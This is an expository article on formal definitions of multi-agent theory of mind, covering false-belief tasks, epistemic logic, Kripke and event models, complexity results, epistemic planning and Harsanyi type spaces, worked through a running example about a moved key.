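# Formal definitions of multi-agent theory of mind and higher-order belief

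## What theory of mind is and what a formal definition has to supply

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to agents and use them to predict what those agents will do. People use it when they explain an action by what somebody wanted or mistakenly thought. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults. Logicians and economists have built mathematical models of closely related abilities, and computer scientists now test for it in language models and try to build it into software agents. In the multi-agent case, several agents model one another at once, so each has beliefs about what the others believe, including what they believe about that agent.

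The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, by showing her short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and her three errors were all on one problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

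Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had attributed to the actor a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They conceded that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place.

False beliefs test theory of mind better than true ones. An observer can predict what someone with a true belief will do from the facts alone, but the facts give the wrong prediction when the belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic false-belief task for children in 1983. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a typical version. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Children are then asked where Murat will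 look when he comes back. Most three-year-olds answer "in the toy box", where the chocolate really is, and they do so too consistently to be guessing. Children begin to pass at around four. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children move from below chance to above it in every community that researchers have compared.

In a harder version, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but Ayla does not notice him. The experimenter then asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The right answer is the drawer, and children need a further one to three years before they give it. Experimenters learn little from the wrong answer, "toy box", because it is both where the chocolate is and where Murat will look. Some researchers therefore have the mother move the chocolate again, to a TV stand, while both children are away. When Arslan and colleagues tested 72 five- and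 six-year-olds this way, only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's actual belief and 29% matched the real location. Most of the children who failed apparently considered what Murat believed but not what Ayla thought he believed. An earlier preliminary study found roughly the opposite, with about 60% of answers matching the real location, so the pattern may depend on details of the task.

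### How researchers count orders

A higher-order belief is a belief about beliefs, such as Ayla's belief about Murat's belief. Researchers number these beliefs by order but disagree on where the numbering starts.

The same ability can be numbered 0, 1 or 2, depending on the scale used. Suppose a child correctly says that Murat thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. Most developmental psychologists would credit the child with first-order theory of mind, which *Shall I Trust You?*, a paper on trust between children and robots, describes as thinking of the kind "I think that you think". Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, would call it second-order, because they count the child's own mental state as the first. On a third scale, depth of mentalizing, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, assign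 −1 to an agent that considers only its own behaviour, and they note that modellers usually give an observer in a false-belief task depth 0.

The disagreement is about labels. Hayashi's *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, a Japanese review of research on second-order belief, traces the two main conventions to Perner and Wimmer (1985), who counted the states that a person represents, and to the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1983), who also counted the person's own state. A person who represents a state of order n under the first convention is a system of order n + 1 under the second.

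It is safest to assign the order to the belief itself. A first-order belief is about the world, not about anyone's beliefs. A second-order belief is about someone's first-order belief, a third-order belief is about someone's second-order belief, and so on. An agent's beliefs of every order make up its belief hierarchy. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, numbers story characters' beliefs in the same way and assigns order 0 to the facts of the story. Verbrugge's *Logic in the Lab* (2013) also uses this numbering and treats "Bob knows that Alice knows" something about the world as second-order. The order of a theory-of-mind ability is then one lower than the order of the belief it involves, because someone who uses first-order theory of mind attributes a first-order belief to another person and so holds a second-order belief.

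### The moved key

A short story with the same plot as the chocolate task, plus a probability, is enough to compare formal proposals. Anna and Ben both know that a key is in a drawer. Anna moves it to a jar. Ben watches her through a window. Anna assigns probability 0.9 to Ben not having looked, in which case he would still believe that the key is in the drawer. Ben knows all this, including her estimate.

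| Order | What Anna believes | What Ben believes |
|---|---|---|
| First | The key is in the jar. | The key is in the jar. |
| Second | With probability 0.9, Ben believes that the key is in the drawer; with probability 0.1, he believes that it is in the jar. | Anna believes that the key is in the jar. |
| Third | With probability 0.9, Ben believes that Anna believes that the key is in the drawer; with probability 0.1, he believes that she believes that it is in the jar. | Anna gives probability 0.9 to Ben's believing that the key is in the drawer. |

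Anna's third-order belief rests on the natural assumption that if Ben had not looked, he would have no reason to think anybody had moved the key, so he would expect Anna to share his outdated belief. The story leaves some beliefs above that level open, such as whether Anna expects Ben, if he did look, to know that she puts the chance at only one in ten. A formal model has to settle this fourth-order belief, explicitly or by a general rule.

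Neither agent is wrong about the key, but Anna puts most of her confidence in a false account of Ben's mind, and Ben knows that she does.

### Some basic concepts

Anna's 0.9 is a degree of belief, a probability that measures how confident an agent is. A probability of 1 means the agent is certain that something is true, and 0 means the agent is certain that it is false. Two people can give different probabilities to the same event without either being mistaken, since they may have different information.

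Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing degrees of belief when evidence comes in. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that Anna hears a floorboard creak near the window. She thinks that a creak has probability 0.6 if Ben was there looking and 0.1 if he was not. Her new probability that he looked is

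(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

One noise has raised it from 0.1 to 0.4.

To get from beliefs to behaviour, theorists usually add a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. The agent's expected utility from an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A best response is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises an agent's expected utility given what it expects the others to do. Suppose Anna wants to keep the key from Ben and expects him to take it if he knows where it is. Losing the key has a utility of −10 for her, carrying it in her pocket has −2, and keeping it in the jar has 0. Before the creak, she gives a probability of 0.1 to Ben knowing where the key is, so leaving it in the jar has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and is her best response. After the creak,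 that probability is 0.4 and the expected utility is 0.4 × (−10) = −4, so she should pocket the key.

Ben can do the same calculation from Anna's position. If he knows her original estimate and how bad each outcome would be for her, he can predict that she will leave the key where it is, and plan to fetch it later. His plan depends on his third-order belief, which may be wrong. If he does not know that Anna heard the creak, he will go to the jar and find it empty.

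These calculations do not treat people as a special kind of object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that the acts of other agents are facts about an uncertain world, like chance events and natural disasters, and that other people's utilities matter to an agent only because they help predict what those people will do.

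Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Anna and Ben both know that the key is in the jar, but this is not common knowledge, because Anna does not know that Ben knows. It would become common knowledge if Ben walked in and they looked into the jar together. Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the players choose best responses, all know that they all do, and so on. Verbrugge points out that people often do not act as this assumption implies.

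The last concept is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty about the state of the world. It specifies the possible states, the agent's available actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the observations the agent may receive in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over the states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward over time. In Anna's case, a state could record where the key is and whether Ben looked, and the creak would be an observation. A plain POMDP includes Ben only as part of the surroundings, through its probabilities, and does not represent him as having a model of Anna.

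### The complaint about missing definitions

Several recent papers say that theory of mind still lacks proper formal definitions. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), who propose their own framework in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, write that recent work on single-agent and multi-agent theory of mind benchmarks for language models lacks "well-formalized terms for multi-agent ToM". They add that most psychological work does not aim to formalise goals, intentions and beliefs, but that logicians have studied these concepts extensively. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes the broader claim that the field has arguably failed to define machine theory of mind formally at all, and proposes a list of principles and a definition.

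The charge looks odd given the history of logic and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge to a 1967 technical report by Morris Friedell. The philosopher David Lewis gave a full philosophical account in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave another definition in 1976. In 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi published a model of players' beliefs about one another at every order. Logicians in philosophy and computer science worked out the logical structure of common knowledge throughout the 1980s. In 2013, Verbrugge told a conference audience that several formal theories they knew well were suited to representing higher-order theory of mind, including epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief) and epistemic game theory (the study of what players believe about one another).

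Verbrugge also objected that epistemic logic usually treats agents as logically omniscient. Such agents know every logical truth and can follow nested knowledge to any depth, which real people cannot do. The older notions may therefore be rigorous but inadequate for explaining human reasoning or building an artificial agent, though whether this is a fair objection depends on the definition's purpose.

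### Eight demands

Researchers have not agreed on a list of requirements for a formal definition, but the existing proposals are together designed to meet eight.

1. A stated content and attitude. Believing that the key is in the jar, knowing it and wanting it to be there lead to different behaviour, so a definition has to specify both what a mental state is about and which kind of state it is.
2. Nesting for any number of agents. Once a third person is involved, what Anna thinks that Ben thinks about Carol's beliefs does not follow from what each of them thinks about the key.
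3. Room for error and disagreement. A framework in which every belief is true, or in which people with the same information must always agree, cannot describe the situations that false-belief tasks set up.
4. A rule of update. Agents learn about one another by watching and listening, and a model without such a rule would leave Anna at 0.9 however many floorboards creaked.
5. A link from belief to action. Beliefs are not observable, so they help in predicting an agent only if the model specifies what an agent with those beliefs and goals will do.
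6. Room in an agent's hypotheses for others as capable as itself. An agent that can conceive only of simpler minds than its own will misjudge its equals, however much evidence it collects.
7. Computability. Somebody who wants to build an agent needs a procedure that finishes, and a definition can be mathematically sound without providing one.
8. A criterion for when a system has the attributed belief. Without one, a formalism describes what an agent would believe under certain assumptions but gives no way of telling whether a given child, animal or program believes it.

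Some of these requirements are harder to meet than they look. On content and attitude, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* separates hard information, which is always true and which the agent never revises, from soft information, which may be false and may change. Ordinary belief is closer to soft information. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), another formal account, objects that dynamic epistemic logic, which models changes in information, collapses knowledge and belief into formally similar operators. Computability is difficult because an agent unsure which of several strategies its opponents are following has to solve a POMDP to find its best response, as Zhu and colleagues observe, and some such planning problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case.

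The criterion of attribution, unlike the other seven, concerns whether a model fits an actual system, which behaviour alone may not settle. Hayashi describes an experiment that John Flavell and colleagues published in 1968. A child sees five cents under one cup and ten under another, secretly removes the money from one of them, and wins if the opponent then picks the empty cup. A child who expects the opponent to go for the larger sum removes the ten cents. A child who thinks the opponent will suspect this removes the five, and one who takes the reasoning a step further removes the ten. A child who removes the ten cents may therefore have reasoned in the simplest of these ways or gone two steps further.

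Questions put to language models have a similar weakness. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move, and each knows that the others saw it, a respondent can answer from that single event without tracking the four points of view separately. Wagner and colleagues conclude from cases like this that success on a task shows that a system used theory of mind only if the task could not be done without it, and that even then the success may come from a spurious correlation. Some philosophers instead hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer reliably predicts what it does. A system that answered the cake question from the last move alone would not meet this standard either, because the prediction would fail if Amy left the room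 before the cake moved.

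## Epistemic logic: belief as a relation between possible worlds

Epistemic logic goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central idea is that an agent believes something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

The language starts from atomic propositions, plain statements such as "the key is in the jar" (written jar), and builds longer formulas with "not", "and" and a belief operator for each agent. If φ is a formula, so is B(Anna, φ), which means that Anna believes φ. Belief operators can nest because φ may itself contain them. B(Ben, jar) ascribes a first-order belief to Ben, and B(Anna, B(Ben, jar)) ascribes a second-order belief to Anna. The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of belief operators nested inside one another, so it matches the order of the belief that the formula ascribes.

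The logician Saul Kripke gave his name to the models that determine which formulas are true. A Kripke model has three parts:

- a set of worlds, each of them a way things might be;
- an accessibility relation for each agent, which is easiest to picture as arrows: an arrow for Anna from world w to world v means that in w she considers v possible;
- a valuation, which lists the atomic propositions that are true at each world.

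The truth clause for belief is then:

B(i, φ) is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that agent i's arrows reach from w.

To evaluate a nested belief, one applies the clause repeatedly, following first one agent's arrows and then another's. A proposition is common belief in a group if it holds at every world reachable through a chain of the members' arrows, however long.

### Consistency, introspection and error

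Without further conditions on the arrows, a model can describe agents with very strange beliefs. For example, an agent with no arrows from some world believes every statement there, even contradictions, because the statement is false in no accessible world. Logicians therefore often adopt the KD45 axioms. K holds in every Kripke model, and D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the arrows.

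| Axiom | Meaning | Condition on an agent's arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | An agent who believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ. | None |
| D | No agent believes a contradiction. | At least one arrow leaves every world. |
| 4 | An agent who believes φ believes that it believes φ. | If arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u. |
| 5 | An agent who does not believe φ believes that it does not. | If arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u. |

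Axioms 4 and 5 give agents perfect insight into their own beliefs. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, use KD45 models to represent human reasoning about other minds but concede that this is an idealised form of belief.

Knowledge has a further axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains as the principle that what is known is true. In the model, this means every world has an arrow to itself, so an agent always counts the actual world among the possibilities. Adding this axiom to KD45 gives S5, the standard logic of knowledge. The logic of belief omits the axiom, so it can represent false belief with a model in which all of an agent's arrows from the actual world may lead to other worlds.

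In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander explains why this matters for false-belief tasks. If Anna knows that Ben knows that the key is in the jar, then she also knows that it is there, a principle Hintikka called transmissibility. Belief cannot be transmissible, because a child who passes the chocolate task believes that the chocolate is in the toy box and that Murat believes it is in the drawer. Transmissibility would require the child to believe that it is in the drawer as well. The converse principle, that agents assume everyone else shares their beliefs, also rules out attributing a false belief to anyone. It fits the three-year-olds who expect Murat to look where the chocolate really is.

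### The moved key in three worlds

Three worlds are enough for the story of the moved key. The actual world is w1.

| World | Where the key is | What Ben did | Anna's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Jar | Looked | w2 | w1 |
| w2 | Jar | Did not look | w2 | w3 |
| w3 | Drawer | Nothing moved | w3 | w3 |

The higher-order beliefs follow from the truth clause:

1. At w2, Ben's only arrow leads to w3, where the key is in the drawer. So B(Ben, drawer) is true at w2.
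2. At w1, Anna's only arrow leads to w2. So B(Anna, B(Ben, drawer)) is true at w1: Anna believes that Ben believes that the key is in the drawer.
3. At w1, Ben's only arrow leads back to w1, where the formula in step 2 is true. So B(Ben, B(Anna, B(Ben, drawer))) is true at w1: Ben believes that Anna believes this of him.

Both agents believe at w1 that the key is in the jar, but this is not common belief, because following Anna's arrow from w1 and then Ben's leads to w3, where the key is not in the jar. Longer chains work the same way for higher-order beliefs, so the six arrows determine both agents' complete belief hierarchies.

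The model above cannot represent Anna's 0.9 probability that Ben did not look, because an arrow is either present or absent. It treats the 0.9 as plain belief and drops the remaining 0.1. If she instead has arrows to both w1 and w2, she has no settled belief about where Ben thinks the key is. Neither version can represent how the creaking floorboard changed her estimate. Type spaces, the probabilistic counterpart of Kripke models, can represent these probabilities.

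### How events change beliefs

A Kripke model describes one moment, so dynamic epistemic logic adds event models, which describe what happens and who notices. An event model resembles a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for it to occur, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. An arrow for Sally from event e to event f means that when e happens, she thinks f may be happening.

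An operation called product update combines the old Kripke model with the event model:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which world w satisfies the precondition of event e.
- An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it has one from w to v and one from e to f.
- The facts at (w, e) are those at w, except where the postcondition of e changes them.

Bolander applies this to the Sally-Anne task, a version of the chocolate task in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box before Sally returns. Before the move, the model has a single world, in which the marble is in the basket, and both agents' arrows lead from that world to itself. The event model for the move contains two events, the transfer and a "skip" event in which nothing happens. Anne's arrow leads from the transfer to itself, and Sally's leads from the transfer to the skip event. The product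 has two worlds, one with the marble in the box and one with it still in the basket. The first is actual, but Sally's arrow leads from it to the second, so she believes the marble is in the basket.

This gives the right answer, but the modeller has to specify in the event model for Anne's move that Sally is not watching. If Sally never leaves the room and the modeller uses the same event model, the logic still implies that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

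Bolander solves this by recording in each world who is watching whom. He adds atomic propositions of the form "i sees j", which mean that agent i observes what agent j does, and makes the arrows between events depend on them. A single generic action, "agent i makes φ true", then covers every move in both stories he formalises. Agents who see i notice the event, and the others think nothing has happened. A second generic action changes who sees whom, for instance when Sally leaves.

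Bolander's second-order example is a chocolate task with the same plot as the moved key. In terms of the key, there are two worlds just before Anna's move, both with the key in the drawer. Ben sees Anna in u0, the actual world, but not in u1. Ben's arrows lead from each world to itself, and both of Anna's lead to u1. The generic action has two events, the move and the skip event. Pairing u0 with the move gives w1, pairing u1 with the move gives w2, and pairing u1 with the skip event gives w3. No arrows lead from w1 to the fourth pair, so it can be ignored. The table above shows the arrows between the other three.

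Bolander proves that an ordinary event model needs at least three events to produce this result from the same starting point. In the smallest such model, the arrows already have the pattern of the final model, so a modeller would have to work out who ends up believing what before writing down the step "Anna moves the key". The generic action always has two events, however many agents there are, while an ordinary event model needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n agents, or 17 for five.

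Bolander judges such formalisations by their robustness and faithfulness. A robust formalism handles as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no fixed limit on the order of belief. In a faithful one, each step of the story corresponds naturally to one formal action, without any ingenuity or extra information from the modeller. Bolander lists six earlier formalisations, four of which stop at first- or second-order attribution. The other two have no such limit, but one has no explicit actions and the other needs a user to specify who observes what and when.

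His own system does better on faithfulness, though someone still has to translate the story into actions. He claims that it is robust but leaves the proof to future work. The system also excludes the many false-belief tasks in which someone says something untrue.

A true announcement can make an agent's beliefs inconsistent if it contradicts what the agent already believes. Suppose Ben tells Anna that he looked. The standard treatment of a truthful announcement deletes the worlds where it is false, here w2 and w3. Anna has no arrow from w1 to itself, so no world is accessible to her and she believes every statement. Bolander proposes handling untruthful announcements and the revision of false beliefs with plausibility models, which rank worlds by how plausible an agent finds them.

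### Unlimited reasoners

Axiom K makes agents logically omniscient. If φ is true at every accessible world and φ implies ψ, then ψ is also true at all those worlds, so the agent believes it. An agent who believes the axioms of arithmetic must believe every theorem of those axioms, including those nobody has thought of.

Real people need help with much shorter inferences. Verbrugge describes experiments with simple games that required second-order theory of mind. With step-by-step training, a clearer display and prompts to think about the opponent, subjects made the best decision in more than 90% of cases. Eye-tracking suggested that even then, most of them reasoned forwards for as long as they could, rather than starting at the end of the game and reasoning backwards, as game theory textbooks recommend.

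A computer has to work out the consequences that a logically omniscient agent believes automatically. Van de Pol and colleagues studied the problem of deciding, given an initial model, a sequence of actions and a formula about beliefs, whether the formula is true after the actions. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The result holds for KD45 models, S5 models and models without conditions on the arrows.

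The problem is hard because each action can multiply the number of worlds in the model by the action's number of events. Twenty actions with two events each can turn one world into more than a million. The problem becomes tractable if both the number of actions and the number of events per action are small. Limiting only one of them is not enough, even with few agents and a short question. Sally-Anne is an easy case because its four actions, with two events each, produce at most 16 worlds from one.

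Theory of mind reasoning, when modelled in dynamic epistemic logic, is NP-hard, and so probably intractable in general, even for formulas of modal depth one. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) conclude that the order of belief is not a source of intractability in this model, though researchers often assume that it makes theory of mind hard to compute. Something else must explain why children find second-order questions so much harder than first-order ones.

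One way to make the agents more realistic is to limit the depth of their reasoning. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) assigns each agent a depth. An agent knows a formula only if the formula is true at all accessible worlds and has a modal depth no greater than the agent's depth. For example, an agent needs a depth of at least 2 to know what Anna believes about Ben's beliefs. Agents can also reason about depth, as in "Anna knows that if Ben has depth at least 5, then he knows p".

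Arthaud and Rinard test this on the muddy children puzzle. Several children, k of whom have mud on their foreheads, can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one is muddy and repeatedly asks whether anyone knows their own state. The muddy children can work out that they are muddy from the others' failure to answer in earlier rounds. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child who solves the puzzle must have depth at least k − 1 and know that it has this depth. These conditions are sufficient if the child also knows of another child with depth at least k − 2, who knows of another with depth at least k − 3, and so on down.

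The limit applies only to nesting, so an agent still knows every logical truth within its depth, however long the proof. Arthaud and Rinard mention other logics that limit the number of inference steps, the computational cost of inferences, or the number of formulas an agent can believe at once. Their own logic extends S5, so its agents have no false beliefs, but Arthaud and Rinard say it could be adapted to weaker logics.

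*Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini, 2019) addresses the complaint that somebody has to supply all the worlds and arrows. It starts with a belief base for each agent, which is a list of the formulas that the agent explicitly believes. These formulas may be about other agents' belief bases. An agent considers a state possible if everything in its base is true there, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all such states.

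Suppose that Anna's base contains "the key is in the jar" and "Ben explicitly believes that the key is in the drawer". In every state that Anna considers possible, Ben's base contains "the key is in the drawer", so Ben considers possible only states in which the key is in the drawer. Anna therefore implicitly believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer, and the modeller does not need to draw w2 or w3 to obtain this result.

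Explicit beliefs need not include their own consequences, so they avoid logical omniscience, but implicit beliefs are still subject to it. Lorini proves that, for implicit belief, this approach makes exactly the same formulas valid as Kripke models without conditions on the arrows. The approach also gives a compact definition of a universal model, one that contains every possible combination of belief bases. But checking a formula in this universal model is PSPACE-hard, whereas checking one in an ordinary Kripke model takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the formula.

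### From beliefs to plans

These logics don't predict what anyone will do. In the three-world model, Ben knows where the key is and what Anna believes, but the model doesn't include whether he wants the key. Leaving out goals can also make the modeled beliefs inaccurate. Bolander notes that if Sally knew Anne wanted the marble, she might suspect Anne had moved it. He leaves out such reasoning, as the Sally-Anne task implicitly does.

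In epistemic planning, a planner receives an initial model, a set of actions and a goal formula, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it without her finding out. If she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office, because she would see him do it in the house.

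The goal comes from outside the logic and is either met or not, so it cannot express a trade-off like Anna's between the risk of losing the key and the nuisance of carrying it. To predict the other agents, a modeller must also decide what they want and whether they cooperate. In one variant of the example, an altruistic post office employee adopts the father's goal and tells him where the parcel is without being asked.

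The plan existence problem asks whether any sequence of the available actions achieves the goal, and it is undecidable in general. Whether it stays undecidable under restrictions depends on what the preconditions and postconditions of events may contain. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the last open case, in which preconditions have depth one and there are no postconditions. In the table, "propositional" means that a condition mentions no beliefs.

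| Preconditions | Postconditions | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | None | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional | Propositional | Decidable |
| Modal depth up to 2 | None | Undecidable |
| Modal depth up to 1 | Propositional | Undecidable |
| Modal depth up to 1 | None | Undecidable for two or more agents, whatever the conditions on their arrows, and for one agent without axiom 5; NP-complete for one agent with axiom 5 |

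Achilleos's proof turns Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable, into a planning problem. Each kind of tile in the puzzle has one string of symbols on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to decide whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and the bottom. In the planning version, the first actions add tiles by lengthening two chains of worlds, and later actions remove matching symbols from the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The construction works because actions can make a model grow without limit.

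The obvious way to make planning decidable is to stop this growth. Achilleos notes that it is enough to limit the length of plans, or to require that no two events in an action have preconditions that could both be true at the same world. The second restriction excludes Bolander's generic actions, since both the move and the skip event can occur at any world. Those actions are still in the decidable part of the table, however, because their conditions are only about who sees whom, not what anyone believes.

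In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) restrict the agents' reasoning instead of the actions. They add an axiom of commutativity to S5: if one agent knows that a second knows something, then the second knows that the first knows it. This makes planning decidable, and they show that two well-known planning systems satisfy the axiom when interpreted in terms of knowledge. A similar axiom for belief would rule out the moved-key example. Anna believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer, so Ben would have to believe that Anna believes it is there, even though he has just watched her put it in the jar.

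## Type spaces: infinite hierarchies of probabilistic belief

John Harsanyi introduced type spaces in a three-part paper of 1967–68 on games whose players may not know their own payoffs or one another's payoffs, resources or information. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, explains why such games are hard to analyse. A player's payoff depends on what the others choose, and their choices depend on what they believe about the game, so the player needs beliefs about their beliefs. The others are in the same position, so the player also needs beliefs about their beliefs about the player's own beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress". Describing one player's state of mind would take infinitely many probability distributions, which Meier says held up the analysis of such games for a long time.

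Harsanyi replaced the infinite list with a type, a compact label that fixes a player's whole belief hierarchy.

### Building the hierarchy

Let S be the set of states of nature, the basic facts that the players may be uncertain about. In the story of the moved key, S contains two states, jar and drawer. With two players, the hierarchy starts as follows:

- A first-order belief is a probability distribution over S.
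- A second-order belief is a joint distribution over S and the other player's possible first-order beliefs.
- A third-order belief is a joint distribution over S and the other player's possible first- and second-order beliefs.

Let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X. Let X₀ = S and Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁) for k ≥ 1, which pairs each member of the previous set with each belief about that set. A belief of order k is then a member of Δ(Xₖ₋₁).

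The distributions have to be joint because separate probabilities lose information. Suppose Carol thinks that the key is equally likely to be in the jar or the drawer, and that Ben is equally likely to be certain it is in the jar or certain it is in the drawer. These probabilities are the same whether Carol is sure that Ben is right or sure that he is wrong. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, points out that only a joint distribution can express the belief that an opponent is rational, because that belief is about how the opponent's choices relate to the opponent's beliefs.

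A second-order belief therefore contains a first-order belief, which has to match the agent's own first-order belief. Anna's second-order belief gives probability 0.1 to "the key is in the jar and Ben is certain that it is there" and 0.9 to "the key is in the jar and Ben is certain that it is in the drawer". Together these give probability 1 to the key being in the jar, which matches her first-order belief. Mathematicians call a hierarchy consistent if every order agrees with the one below it in this way. Game theorists usually call it coherent, but "coherent" can also mean that an agent is certain of its own beliefs, so "consistent" is clearer.

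### How a type replaces the hierarchy

A type space for two players consists of the set S of states, a set of types for each player, and a rule that gives each type a probability distribution over pairs of a state and a type of the other player. Anna's types assign no probabilities to her own beliefs, so the type space cannot represent her being uncertain about them. *From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2017) extends the distribution to include the player's own type and requires the player to be certain of that type.

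The moved-key example needs two types for each person. Anna has type a if she has moved the key and a0 if she has not. Ben has type b-saw if he watched her move it and b-not if he did not.

| Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| a | 0.1 for (jar, b-saw) and 0.9 for (jar, b-not) |
| a0 | 1 for (drawer, b-not) |
| b-saw | 1 for (jar, a) |
| b-not | 1 for (drawer, a0) |

In the actual situation, the key is in the jar, Anna is of type a and Ben is of type b-saw. These four rows are the whole model, even though Anna's types refer to Ben's and his refer to hers. Replacing each of the other player's types with its first-order belief gives a player's second-order belief, replacing them with their second-order beliefs gives the third-order belief, and so on. For example, type a assigns probability 0.9 to b-not, which is certain that the key is in the drawer, so Anna's second-order belief assigns 0.9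 to Ben being certain that it is there. Type b-not is also certain that Anna is of type a0, which is certain that the key is in the drawer, so her third-order belief assigns 0.9 to Ben being certain that she is certain it is there. The other beliefs up to the third order also match those of the story.

The original story left open whether Anna expects that Ben, if he looked, would know she gives only a one in ten chance to his having looked. In the type space she does expect this, because b-saw is certain that Anna is of type a. A modeller who wants her to expect something else has to add types. For example, Anna might think that if Ben looked, he would take her to be certain that he had not. This needs a third type of Anna, who assigns probability 1 to (jar, b-not), and a third type of Ben, who is certain that Anna is of that third type. Type a then assigns probability 0.1 to this new type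 of Ben instead of to b-saw.

### From types to choices

Game theorists often let S contain the players' possible actions, so that a type includes a prediction of what the other player will do. A player is rational if their action is a best response to this prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a game like the following, in which Anna chooses the row, Ben chooses the column, and Anna's payoff comes first.

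| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Ben gets more from left than from right whatever Anna does, so if he is rational, he never plays right, whatever his type. If Anna is certain that he is rational, she assigns probability 0 to right. Top is then better for her than bottom in every remaining case, so she does not play bottom. The reasoning stops there, leaving each player two actions.

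An action is strictly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of actions, does better whatever the others do. By a general theorem, rational players who have common belief in everyone's rationality choose only actions that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Conversely, for every surviving action, there is a type space in which such players could choose it.

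This result does not guarantee that the players' predictions are correct. Anna may play top because she expects Ben to play left, while Ben plays centre because he expects Anna to play middle. Each then gets 1 instead of 3, though both are rational and commonly believe that they are. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies.

### The common prior

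Most applications of type spaces also assume a common prior. This is a single probability distribution P over all combinations of a state and a type for each player, from which every type's beliefs follow by updating on the fact that the player is of that type. The moved key does not fit this assumption:

1. Ben of type b-not is certain of (drawer, a0), so P must give probability 0 to (jar, a, b-not).
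2. Anna of type a gives probability 0.9 to (jar, b-not), so P must give (jar, a, b-not) a probability of 0.9 × P(a).
3. Therefore 0.9 × P(a) = 0, and P(a) = 0.

Type b-saw is certain of type a, so type b-saw also has probability 0. The only distribution left gives probability 1 to the case in which Anna never touched the key.

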